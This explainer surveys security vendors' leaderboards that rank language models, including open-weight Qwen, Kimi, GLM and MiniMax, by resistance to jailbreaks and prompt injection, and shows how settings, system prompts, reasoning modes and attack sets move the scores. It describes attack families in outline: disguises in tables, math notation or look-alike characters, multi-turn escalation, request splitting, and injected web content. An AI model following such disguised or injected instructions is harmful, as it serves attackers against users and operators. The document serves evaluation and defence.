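# Security vendors' leaderboards of jailbreak resistance in open AI models

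## What a security vendor's model leaderboard is, and who publishes one

Several companies that sell AI security products also publish rankings of language models by how well they resist attempts to misuse them. The rankings include both closed models, which developers offer only as a service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the best-known open-weight models come from four Chinese families: Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, and MiniMax, from the company of the same name.

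F5, a network-security company in Seattle, runs one of these rankings, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. On 23 November 2026, its sixth row listed Qwen 3.8-Max with a score of 92.31 on the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. The row also gave three other figures. Based on the column headings in an earlier 2026 edition, these are average performance on capability tests (40.20%), a risk-to-performance ratio (0.71), and a "cost of security" (8.67), which relates the price of running the model to its CASI score.

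Qwen 3.8-Max ranks sixth for resistance to F5's attacks. Its CASI of 92.31 doesn't mean that it stopped 92.31% of them, because F5 weighs attacks by how much damage they do and how much effort they take. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, is one row down with a CASI of 92.30, a hundredth of a point lower. A buyer would probably care more about the other columns. The Claude model scores 53.40% on performance against Qwen's 40.20%, and its cost-of-security figure is 65.01 against 8.67.

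The board doesn't show whether a model's weights can be downloaded, and it lists only ten models. If an open-weight model is missing, readers can't tell whether it scored badly or wasn't tested, unless F5 discusses it in its monthly commentary, as it did with GLM-5 in March 2026.

### The terms, with one harmless example

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a public library's online assistant runs on a model whose developer trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A visitor who gets it to name the murderer, perhaps by disguising the question, has found a jailbreak.

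In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker's instructions replace the operator's. Suppose the library has told its assistant to recommend books from the library's own shelves. A bookseller hides text on a web page telling any assistant that reads it to recommend his shop, and the library's assistant does so. The attack has succeeded even though the assistant's answer contains nothing forbidden.

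A careful library would try all this itself before opening the service to the public. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, and the attack set is the prompts or procedures that the testers use. An attack can be single-turn, using one message, or multi-turn, building up over a conversation. If the library makes fifty attempts and the assistant gives the ending away in nine of them, the assistant's attack success rate (ASR) is 18%, and a lower rate is safer. Enkrypt AI, a Boston startup with its own leaderboard, explains that a jailbreak score of 18% means 18% of the jailbreak tests got through.

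A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, reads the fifty replies and decides which nine count. This is difficult because a reply might refuse and then reveal the name anyway, or it might confidently name the wrong character.

The library could also add a guardrail, a filter outside the model that blocks any reply containing the murderer's name before it reaches the public. If the model is open-weight, the library can choose the host (the company or machine that runs it) and may well have to supply the guardrail too.

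### Five steps from a model to a rank

Every publisher has to set the model's configuration, choose the attacks, run them, judge the replies and combine the verdicts into a score. The choices made at each step can change a model's rank.

A model's score can depend on its settings and, for open-weight models, on who hosts it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests by the networking company Cisco on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. With the model's reasoning mode off, multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time. Turning on that mode, which has the model work through a request before it answers, cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points. Cisco tests models without added guardrails for its own leaderboard, but Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced the leaderboard for the company, concede that some cloud providers apply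 filters that testers cannot turn off.

The attacks differ even more between publishers. CalypsoAI, the Irish startup that created CASI, began with a library of more than 10,000 prompts and an AI agent that tailors attacks to a target, according to SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard for AI models* (2025). F5 has since bought the company, and the library grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month, according to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025). Lakera, a security company with offices in Zurich and San Francisco, objects to testing a model in isolation with large numbers of static prompts. It gives each model a job in a setting such as finance or healthcare, then attacks it through both the user's messages and documents that the model reads.

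The number of test prompts also varies. RiskRubric, a rating scheme led by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, started with more than 200 adversarial prompts per model. Cisco's researchers sent about 30,000 single-turn prompts to 15 closed models, or about 2,000 per model if spread evenly.

A model's rank can depend on how the testers run the attacks. In the same Cisco study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from an ASR of about 18% on single messages to 73% in multi-turn conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did rather poorly on single messages but had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, about 8%. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn rates two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security.

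F5 keeps a separate board for prolonged attacks. Its Agentic Resistance Score, or ARS, also runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer models, but the attackers are autonomous AI agents that adapt as they go. The two boards can differ widely. In August 2026, F5 Labs ranked Claude Fable 5 first for CASI but did not list it in the top ten for ARS, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 ranked seventh for ARS and was missing from the CASI list. One board listed MiniMax's M3, and the other listed two versions of the older M2.7. F5 does not explain whether the absent models scored badly or had not yet been tested against the agents.

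The judge that scores a model's replies needs a definition of failure, and Lakera and Cisco use different ones. Lakera counts a reply as a failure if an attacker made the model break the rules and purpose of its assigned job, so a harmless sentence can fail if the operator had ruled it out. Cisco tests for harmful or malicious responses, and its leaderboard shows how many prompts each model refused and how many got through. A model could therefore do well by one definition and badly by the other, even if both tests were scored correctly.

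Finally, the leaderboards differ in how they calculate scores. Cisco gives single-turn and multi-turn resistance equal weight. RiskRubric gives a letter grade that reflects published documentation as well as jailbreak tests, and its first version also counted the developer's reputation, so a grade can change for reasons unrelated to attacks.

### Who publishes them

Enkrypt AI was an early publisher of a model leaderboard. Global Security Mag's *Enkrypt AI Unveils LLM Safety Leaderboard* described it in May 2024 as a new part of Sentry, the company's suite of red-teaming and guardrail products. VentureBeat counted as many as 36 open and closed models, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in first place. By July 2025, Enkrypt AI's list had grown to 13 pages.

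CalypsoAI followed on 26 February 2025 with a leaderboard of a dozen models, on which Microsoft's open model Phi-4 placed second with a CASI of 94.25. F5 relaunched the leaderboard under its own name that September. Lakera released its index in June 2025. It included open-weight models from Meta, Google and DeepSeek but none from Qwen, Kimi, GLM or MiniMax, so it is of little direct use to someone choosing among those four.

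Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) lists the security companies Noma, Harmonic and Haize Labs as partners in RiskRubric. Sima (2025) wrote in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* that it covered more than 40 models that August. Six weeks later, the press release Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025) put the number in the hundreds. The "first-ever" claim is overstated, since Enkrypt's leaderboard was already sixteen months old.

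Cisco opened its LLM Security Leaderboard on Monday 23 March 2026 (Ortiz, 2026, *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*). Its launch post gives no count of models, but the leaderboard covers more than the 15 closed models in Cisco's report *Proprietary Problems* (2026), according to that report. Unlike the other vendors, Promptfoo, which makes a red-teaming tool, offered no ranking on its *Foundation Model Security Reports* page in October 2025, only separate reports on four models.

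| Publisher and title | Launch | What it scores | Models covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI, LLM Safety Leaderboard | May 2024 | Risk of jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxic output; lower is safer | Up to 36 at launch | VentureBeat |
| CalypsoAI Security Leaderboard, now F5's | 26 February 2025 | CASI, for jailbreaks and prompt injection; higher is safer | 12 at launch | SiliconANGLE |
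| Lakera, AI Model Risk Index | June 2025 | How easily attacks pull a model off its assigned job; lower is safer | 14 at launch | Lakera |
| RiskRubric | 4 August 2025; general release 18 September | Transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation; grades A to F | More than 40 in August 2025 | Sima |
| Promptfoo, Foundation Model Security Reports | Online by October 2025 | Data leaks, illegal or harmful content, misinformation; no ranking | 4 in October 2025 | Promptfoo |
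| Cisco, LLM Security Leaderboard | 23 March 2026 | Resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks; higher is safer | More than 15 by May 2026 | Ortiz; Cisco |

F5's and Lakera's scores are easy to misread because their scales run in opposite directions. A 90 is a good result on F5's scale, where higher is better, but it would have ranked third from last on Lakera's in June 2025.

### Standing leaderboards and one-off reports

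Vendors add new models to a standing leaderboard and revise its scores as testing continues. F5 updates its leaderboards monthly, and Cisco does so on what it calls a rolling basis. A one-off report records how one model, or a fixed group of models, performed against one set of attacks at one time. Promptfoo and SPLX, another red-teaming company, publish one-off reports. Cisco publishes both a standing leaderboard and one-off reports.

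One-off reports attract press coverage but go out of date quickly. In March 2025, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025) covered an audit in which the British testing firm Holistic AI gave that model a perfect score. Three months later, Lakera gave the same model a risk score of 31.54%, which was still second best of fourteen. The model had not necessarily got worse, because the two firms ran different tests and the perfect score depended as much on Holistic AI's attack set as on Claude.

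Other organisations have also started leaderboards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four closed models in July 2026, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the Safety Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compares open-weight and proprietary models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Testing legitimate requests matters because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

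### Why buyers of open models look at them

The developer of a closed model controls the service around it, so it can add filters, watch for abuse and fix a weakness for all its customers at once. Anyone who downloads open weights and runs them in-house has to do that work themselves, because the developer cannot intervene. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI safety startup Gray Swan, made this point when the company launched its own safety tracker in December 2026, saying of anyone hosting an open-weight model that "you want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in" (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

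Inside companies, the demand for leaderboards comes from the need to choose and approve models. Sima describes engineers who mix general-purpose models with specialist ones such as Mistral and Qwen, and security chiefs who must approve each model with little information while the engineers wait. Sahi Agarwal, a co-founder of Enkrypt, told VentureBeat that he expected risk and governance teams to use his leaderboard to decide which models product teams may use. F5 (2026) also intends its leaderboards to help companies choose a model before putting it into production. CalypsoAI had noticed by 2025 that many enterprises favoured open models they could run on their own hardware, which is where a ranking matters most.

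Cisco's researchers concluded from a study of closed models that, if no base model withstands repeated attempts, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The deployer of an open model must then build or buy guardrails, monitoring and further red teaming, quite possibly from a company that publishes a leaderboard. In its disclaimer, Cisco offers its scores "as-is", does not guarantee that any model is safe, and makes users solely responsible for assessing whether a model suits their purpose.

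## What exactly is tested when an open model is scored

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it published the model's weights, which are about a trillion numbers. To get answers from the model, someone has to load the weights onto machines, decide how precisely to store them, wrap each message in the format the model expects, and choose what standing instructions it gets. A vendor that publishes a score for "Kimi K2" has tested the weights together with those choices.

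Sometimes it is unclear even which weights were tested. In August 2026, Cisco's leaderboard listed "Qwen3 235b A22b 2507". Alibaba published that release as two sets of weights, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't, and the entry doesn't show which Cisco attacked. F5 Labs' archived table for April 2025 lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B twice, with scores of 71.46 and 52.91. Only the commentary below the table shows that the lower score belongs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

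### How the settings move a score

A host can put a filter in front of the model. When the filter blocks a harmful prompt, the tester gets an error or a stock refusal, and the judge records a failed attack. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed against the model alone, and the filter catches half of those 40. The attack success rate (ASR) drops to 20%, although the weights are unchanged. A company that downloads the same weights and runs them in its own data centre without the filter gets an ASR of 40%.

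This may have mattered on CalypsoAI's first leaderboard, from February 2025, which F5 Labs still keeps online. It had a column for where each model came from. Four open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba came from Hugging Face, which distributes open weights and also runs them for customers, and they scored between 67.77 and 74.79. Phi-4 came from Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, and scored 94.25. If Azure filtered the traffic, the filtering accounts for some of Phi-4's lead of nearly 20 points. But Phi-4 may just be hard to break with a single message. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's study of eight open-weight models, measured a single-turn ASR of 6.35% for it, the joint lowest. The source column would have helped readers ask whether the host affected later models' scores, but it was gone by March.

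Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. A trillion parameters fill about two terabytes of memory at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits, so a host has a strong reason to round them. Rounding slightly shifts the probability of every word the model might write next. This usually changes little, but a refusal often depends on the first few words of a reply, and if refusing and complying were almost equally likely, a small shift could change the result in either direction. CL Security Labs, a small testing firm, lists "Kimi-K2.5 FP4" in its ranking, so readers know it attacked a copy in FP4, a four-bit format. To find out whether rounding made the model more or less resistant, someone would have to run the same attacks on an unrounded copy.

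A chat template adds hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Developers train a model to refuse requests formatted with one particular template. If a tester's software uses another, the formatting won't match the model's safety training, and the model may continue writing where it would normally refuse. Some templates also insert a short default system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) when the operator supplies none, so two testers who both report "no system prompt" may have sent different text.

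Chance also affects the results. Chang and colleagues warn that a prompt which fails once may succeed when an attacker sends it again. They leave for later work an experiment that would repeat each prompt three and five times to see how much the results depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They queried their models through "API endpoints or local inference setups" but don't specify which they used for each model, so their results for Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.5-Air can't be traced to a host.

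### Kimi K2 with three system prompts

SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) compares how well Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resist attacks as the system prompt changes. SPLX attacked both models first with no system prompt, then with a basic one containing the kind of instructions a typical business software product would use, and finally with a "hardened" one from its own Prompt Hardening tool, which rewrites the instructions in response to earlier failures. The figures are pass rates, so higher is safer.

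| System prompt | Model | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kimi K2 | 1.55% | 4.47% | 0.00% |
| None | Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.63% | 39.72% | 0.00% |
| Basic | Kimi K2 | 44.56% | 65.08% | 72.52% |
| Basic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.98% | 99.20% | 93.81% |
| Hardened | Kimi K2 | 59.52% | 82.70% | 86.39% |
| Hardened | Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.69% | 98.77% | 92.97% |

Most of Kimi's improvement came from the basic system prompt, which added 43 points to its security score. Hardening the prompt added another 15. The zeros for business alignment are probably an artefact. If those tests check whether a model follows the operator's rules, a model without a system prompt has none to follow.

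Claude scores higher than Kimi whenever both have the same kind of prompt, apart from one tie at zero. A ranking based on only one of SplxAI's three set-ups would still have put the two models in the right order, but the gap between them would have depended on the set-up. On safety, Claude leads by 35 points with no prompt and by 16 with a hardened one. Mixing the set-ups can reverse the order, because Kimi with the basic prompt beats Claude with no prompt in all three columns. SplxAI gets one of these mixed comparisons wrong in a headline takeaway, which says that Claude with no prompt outperformed Kimi's hardened safety baseline. Its own table has Claude at 39.72% and Kimi at 82.70%.

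Two models this far apart are easy to rank, but on the F5 leaderboard of November 2026, Qwen 3.8-Max and Claude Fable 5.1 were only 0.01 points apart. The prompt moved one model's security score here by 58 points and another's by 49, so there is no reason to expect models with close scores to keep their order when the prompt changes.

The hardened rows are somewhat suspect because SPLX sells the tool that generated the prompt, and that tool learns from failed tests. If SPLX then reran the same attacks, the gain overstates how well the prompt would hold up against new ones. SPLX doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't tell whether the small drop in Claude's safety score after hardening is a side effect or noise. It also doesn't name the host or precision used for Kimi.

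### Reasoning on and off

Cisco's comparison of Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on is about as well controlled as these tests get, because the attacks and the rest of the set-up stayed the same. With reasoning on, multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and single-turn ASR fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. Chance can't plausibly explain the multi-turn drop. Cisco made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks on 15 models, in 1,456 conversations. Even if each conversation counts as a single trial, which gives roughly 97 per model, the margin of error on each rate is about 10 percentage points, much smaller than the drop of almost 45.

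Under the equal weighting on Cisco's leaderboard, these figures would give Grok 4.1 Fast a score of about 39% with reasoning off and about 66% with it on. Sambamoorthy and colleagues call anything below 50% "Poor" and 50 to 69% "Fair", so turning reasoning on would move the model up one band.

According to Help Net Security, Cisco's researchers did not find this kind of variation reported on any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. They seem to have missed the F5 board. In its October 2025 commentary, F5 Labs gave Grok 4 Fast a CASI of 80.69 with reasoning and 70.65 without, and concluded that working through a request step by step brings "meaningful security benefits". CASI points and ASR points measure different things, so the sizes of the two gaps can't be compared. Six months earlier, F5 Labs had warned in the same commentary that stronger reasoning was introducing new vulnerabilities.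 These findings could both be true, because a model that reasons first has more chance to notice what a request is for, but it can also follow a complicated disguise that a simpler model would fail to understand.

Both Grok models are closed, but F5's archive includes an open-weight pair that is loosely relevant. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the output of a reasoning model. The reasoning version and the original had almost the same CASI in February 2025 (74.42 and 74.79), but in March the reasoning version scored 71.70 and the original 55.57. The March gap is in the same direction as Grok's, but DeepSeek's training also changed the model's weights, which could explain the gap as well as the reasoning does. A proper test would run the same attacks on one open model, such as Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off and on.

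Until someone does that for the model in question, it would be unwise to assume either that Grok's 45 points carry over or that the effect is zero. A reader who takes an unlabelled score at face value makes the second assumption.

### What the vendors disclose

Cisco labels the reasoning mode for some models but not others. Its August 2026 list of more than 100 models has separate entries for Grok 4 Fast, 4.1 Fast and 4.20 with and without reasoning, but only one entry for Qwen3-32B, with no mode given. The data behind the list includes an identifier for each model and whether its weights are open or closed, but not the host or precision. In its May 2026 report, Cisco asks model providers to document how reasoning modes, temperature, system-prompt settings and guardrail tiers affect safety. The same request could be made of leaderboard publishers, including Cisco.

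Cisco discloses more about guardrails. Sambamoorthy and colleagues warn about cloud providers' filters, but they don't mark which scores the filters may have affected. This is what a buyer of an open-weight model most needs to know, because the downloaded weights don't include the cloud provider's filter.

F5's article on its method describes the testing as covering "base model and AI system security" and does not mention hosts, precision, chat templates, system prompts or reasoning modes. The board has become somewhat more informative. By November 2026 F5 Labs had rows named "Grok 4.7 High", "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort" and "Claude Opus 5.5 Reasoning", although Qwen 3.8-Max had no setting in its name. In August it had listed MiniMax M2.7 and MiniMax M2.7 Turbo separately on the agentic board. Their resistance scores differed by less than a point and their capability scores by almost 10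 points. "Turbo" may mean a faster or more compressed copy, but F5 doesn't explain it.

Since July 2025, F5 Labs has taken the figures in its performance column from Artificial Analysis. The CASI and the capability score in one row therefore come from different testers, who may not have used the same host or reasoning mode. If a model's safety was tested with reasoning on and its capability with reasoning off, or the reverse, the risk-to-performance ratio would not accurately describe either configuration.

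However fully testers disclose their methods, they can't report details of a closed model that its developer hides. When Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 in April 2026, after Grok 3 had scored as low as 17.94, F5 Labs couldn't tell whether xAI had permanently changed the model's behaviour or just rewritten a system prompt. A tester can avoid this problem with an open model by running the weights on its own machines. It can then publish the exact version of the weights, the precision, the template and the prompt, so that anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test.

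### Bare model or working product

Cisco tests bare models to keep the comparison fair, since each company that deploys a model builds a different system around it. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told Help Net Security that the base model "sets the floor on what any production system can achieve" and that guardrails reduce risk without removing it. Cisco gave another reason, specific to open weights, when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI built to classify content. *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* explains that Cisco attacked them in conversation, which is not their intended use, because anyone can deploy them that way. Both are now on Cisco's leaderboard alongside ordinary chat models.

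That argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who downloads weights to misuse them can skip the jailbreak and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Chang and colleagues discuss this danger themselves. Resistance to jailbreak prompts matters mainly to honest deployers whose users may not be honest, and those deployers will almost always write a system prompt.

The bare model's score is not a reliable minimum either, because connecting a model to other things can make it less safe. In SPLX's tests the bare model did score lowest, with Kimi starting near zero and rising with every layer. But in May 2025, CalypsoAI's researchers reported that a model that looks secure in isolation can expose new weaknesses inside a larger system. With every model they tested that way, they extracted the system prompt, got the model to disobey it, and pulled out personal data when the model had access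 to a document store, which a bare model lacks.

Testing a realistic deployment catches these failures, and Chang and colleagues recommend that companies red-team models in the context of their intended business use. Lakera builds its index on a similar idea by assigning every model a role. But someone has to invent the deployment. A prompt written for a bank may suit one model better than another, and if a vendor writes the prompt with its own product, the test also measures that product. A retailer can learn only a limited amount from a test designed around a bank.

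The most useful compromise for a public ranking would be to test every model both without a system prompt and with one ordinary, published prompt, and to state the host and reasoning mode. The prompt doesn't need to be elaborate. SPLX's basic set-up accounted for most of Kimi K2's improvement from failing nearly every test to passing about half or more. A buyer could then see how a model responds to ordinary instructions before paying to test it in the actual product.

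## How vendors choose their attacks

Two vendors can test the same copy of a model with the same settings and still disagree about how safe it is, because they attack it differently. Every attack combines a goal with a method. In the library example, a visitor who wants the murderer's name can ask for it outright, disguise the question, or work up to it over several messages. A vendor chooses the goals and methods, and decides whether to send every model the same messages or let the attacker adapt to each model's replies.

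F5 looks for newly published methods every month. Cisco works through a fixed list, Promptfoo's software writes new tests for each target, and Lakera collected attacks from people playing a game.

### F5's monthly search

In August 2025, CalypsoAI (2025) first used a team of AI agents to build the whole attack set for its leaderboard. The agents went through more than 3,000 online publications about weaknesses in language models and kept 300 methods that looked new and could work through a prompt. They narrowed these to 20, which they submitted to the company's human researchers for approval. Then they wrote 10,000 prompts, trying the methods in different forms to find what worked best against various models. If the researchers approved all 20, an even split would be 500 prompts per method, but CalypsoAI doesn't give the breakdown.

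F5 Labs usually highlights one new family of attack in its monthly commentary. June's attacks hid a harmful instruction inside an ordinary task, such as filling in a table. July's used formatting rules to steer the model away from its usual refusal wording, and August's put the request into mathematical notation. September's used characters that look alike but have different digital codes, and October's used word games.

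Nearly all of these attacks are disguises, which can fail on a model too simple to follow them. CalypsoAI gave this explanation in September for why GPT-5 Nano scored 86.44, GPT-5 Mini 84.14 and the full-sized GPT-5 only 82.34. If this is right, an attack set full of elaborate disguises favours weaker models, and part of a small model's CASI score comes from failing to understand the attacks rather than from good safety training.

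A monthly search keeps the attacks fresh. CalypsoAI attributed a 12.5% fall in the average CASI that August to the new prompts. The drawback is that scores from different months come from different tests.

### Cisco's fixed list

Cisco starts from the classification of threats in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). The framework covers a system's life from development to deployment, groups of agents working together, and inputs other than text. Sambamoorthy and colleagues map each of the leaderboard's attacks to this framework.

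The leaderboard itself tests only a small part of this. The August 2026 data behind it, from Cisco, has two techniques, jailbreaking and direct prompt injection, split into five sub-techniques. Below these come 55 named "procedures", which are ways of wording or encoding a request, from Morse code to role-play. There are also 21 types of content that an attacker might want, from malware to profanity. For conversations, Cisco has 96 categories of harm and five strategies:

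- escalating gradually from innocent questions
- using an ambiguous context to mislead the model
- breaking a request into harmless-looking parts and reassembling the answers
- giving the model a persona
- rewording the request after a refusal

Because every model is tested on the same list, a reader can compare two models on one kind of attack and see where each is weak. But the overall rates are much more reliable than any detailed breakdown, which would have few prompts in each category. Pairing every procedure with every content type would make 1,155 combinations, and in its study of closed models Cisco sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, on average fewer than two per combination.

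The five sub-techniques leave out indirect prompt injection, such as the instructions the bookseller hid on his web page. A company that wants an agent to read its incoming email would learn little about its main risk from this leaderboard.

Cisco and F5 draw on some of the same literature. The two attack families that F5 added to its leaderboard in July and September 2025 are also on Cisco's list, but the mathematical disguise and the word games are not.

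### Promptfoo's tests for each target

Promptfoo's red-teaming tool is open source, so anyone can read how it makes its attacks. It bases them on the user's description of the application under test, so a bank's chatbot and a travel agent's chatbot get different tests. Plugins, each covering one kind of risk, generate requests that the application should refuse. Strategies then rework those requests, for instance by encoding them or spreading them over a conversation.

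Promptfoo lists its checks in reports on four models, including the open-weight Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1. The checks cover personal data leaked through social engineering, instructions hidden in invisible characters, attempts to waste computing resources, dangerous or unauthorised advice, impersonation, and political and religious bias.

This is probably the most useful of the four approaches for a company testing its own product, because the attacks fit what the product does. It's less suited to ranking models, because a gap between two models could just mean that one got harder questions, unless the tester reuses the same batch of generated tests for every model.

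### Lakera's b3 and the threat snapshot

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes b3, the "backbone breaker benchmark", which Lakera built with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The backbone is the language model inside an AI agent. The benchmark is separate from Lakera's AI Model Risk Index.

An agent works in a loop. Its software gathers the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model outputs an answer or a tool call, and the software acts on it and prepares the next input. The model retains nothing between calls, so each input must contain everything it needs for the next step.

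Testers can simulate the moment an attack reaches an agent without building the rest of the agent. Bazinska and colleagues call this moment a threat snapshot. It contains the model's full input, the place where the attack goes, the attacker's goal, and a rule that scores the reply from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to that goal. Testers insert an attack, call the model once and score the reply.

In one snapshot, a travel assistant assembles a week's itinerary from several web pages, one of which the attacker controls. The attacker wants the itinerary to include a link to a fraudulent payment site, and the score depends on how much of the link appears in the reply. Other snapshots involve a cycling coach with a secret system prompt, a legal assistant that can see protected witness information, and a chatbot whose memory an attacker has altered so that it will talk only about Winnie the Pooh.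 In six of the ten applications, the attack arrives indirectly, through something the model reads.

Each application comes in three versions, making 30 snapshots. The first has a system prompt with minimal security instructions. The second has a stricter prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack. The third has the minimal prompt but also uses the same model as a judge to check for attacks.

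### From 194,331 attacks to 210

Lakera collected attacks by recruiting 947 people for a trial of its game, *Gandalf: Agent Breaker*. The game assigned each player one of seven models at random and scored every attempt from 0 to 100. A score above 75 let the player move up a level. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

The researchers ran every successful attack again on all seven models and averaged the results. For each application and each of the three levels of defence, they kept the seven attacks with the highest averages, 210 in all, or about 0.1% of the total. A model under test faces all 21 of an application's attacks at each of the three levels, five times over, for 3,150 replies in all. Its vulnerability score is the average across these replies, with each snapshot weighted equally, and a lower score is safer.

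The selection made the test much harder. The 210 attacks average a score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for those in the public dataset. Lakera keeps the stronger attacks private to limit misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the benchmark. Outsiders can run the public code with the weaker attacks, but they can't reproduce the ranking.

### What b3 found

The preprint covered 31 models. Bazinska and colleagues report 34 models in the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but the list at the back of the revised paper has 35 entries. The added models include Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

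Most models that could run with reasoning on or off were less vulnerable with it on. Lakera reports an average improvement of about 15% in its summary of the 31-model version. Cisco also found Grok 4.1 Fast less vulnerable with reasoning on, but the effect was much larger, so Grok is a poor guide to how reasoning affects models in general. Two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano, became more vulnerable with more reasoning.

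Model size made no meaningful difference when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, larger models did modestly better, mostly because the smallest did badly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.44, almost the same as gpt-oss-20b, which is a sixth of the size and scored 0.45. CalypsoAI saw an advantage for small models, but Lakera's results don't show one. This may be because Lakera's attacks are ones that players found to work across seven models, rather than puzzles that a small model might not understand.

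More capable models were generally safer, but GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest capability scores yet ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Kimi K2 Thinking was still the most secure open-weight model, with a score of 0.34, and did better than GPT-5.1 did with reasoning turned off.

Closed models did better overall, but Bazinska and colleagues point out that they tested closed models with whatever filters the providers add, and open models without any. They also reached most of the open models, including all those from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. They don't name the final host or the numerical precision, so some of the gap could come from how the open models were run.

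### Eight open models, one message or many

b3 tests one call to the model at a time. Cisco's November 2025 study of eight open-weight models compared single messages with whole conversations. For the single-turn test, Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 prompts from a private database. For the multi-turn test, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, play the attacker. It pursued one of 96 harmful aims using one of Cisco's five strategies and adjusted its messages to the replies, usually over five to ten turns. The same model also judged whether it had succeeded, which creates problems of its own.

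| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points | Multi-turn as a multiple of single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.53 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.32 | 6.2 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.94 | 6.5 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.85 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.58 | 4.4 |
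| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.48 | 6.8 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.32 | 5.2 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.81 | 4.2 |

The two tests rank the models differently. Gemma is fifth on single messages but first on conversations, while Phi-4 drops from a tie for first to fourth. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.62, where 1 would mean identical orders and around 0 would mean unrelated ones.

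Most of the disagreement comes from Gemma-3-1B, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.83. With one billion parameters, it is by far the smallest model in the group. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety training for Gemma's results, but CalypsoAI's point about small models suggests that Gemma may lose track of a long conversation because of its size, or give answers too poor to help an attacker. Testing the larger Gemma 3 models on the same conversations would help to settle this. Cisco's leaderboard has since added three of these larger models, which companies are also more likely to deploy.

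Cisco claims a two- to tenfold increase in both the study and the blog post announcing it, but the results don't support that range. The smallest multiple, about 1.7 for Gemma, could round to two, but the largest, about 8.5 for Phi-4, is well short of ten. The averages, 13.11% and 64.21%, differ by a factor of 4.9.

The multiple is a poor measure of danger. Phi-4 has the highest multiple because it resisted single-message attacks so well, but conversational attacks succeeded more often against four of the other models. Mistral Large-2 had the highest attack success rate on both tests, but its multiple was only 4.2.

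The number of conversations is also unclear. Combining 96 aims with five strategies makes 480 conversations per model, or 3,840 for all eight, yet Chang and colleagues report 499 "across all models". If 499 is the total, each model had about 62 conversations, the margin of error on each rate is up to 12 points, and Gemma's 14-point lead over GPT-OSS-20b could be luck. If they meant 499 per model, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the lead is secure. The second reading seems more likely, because 62 conversations per model would leave about 12 for each strategy, too few to yield a rate like the 94.78% they report for one strategy against Mistral.

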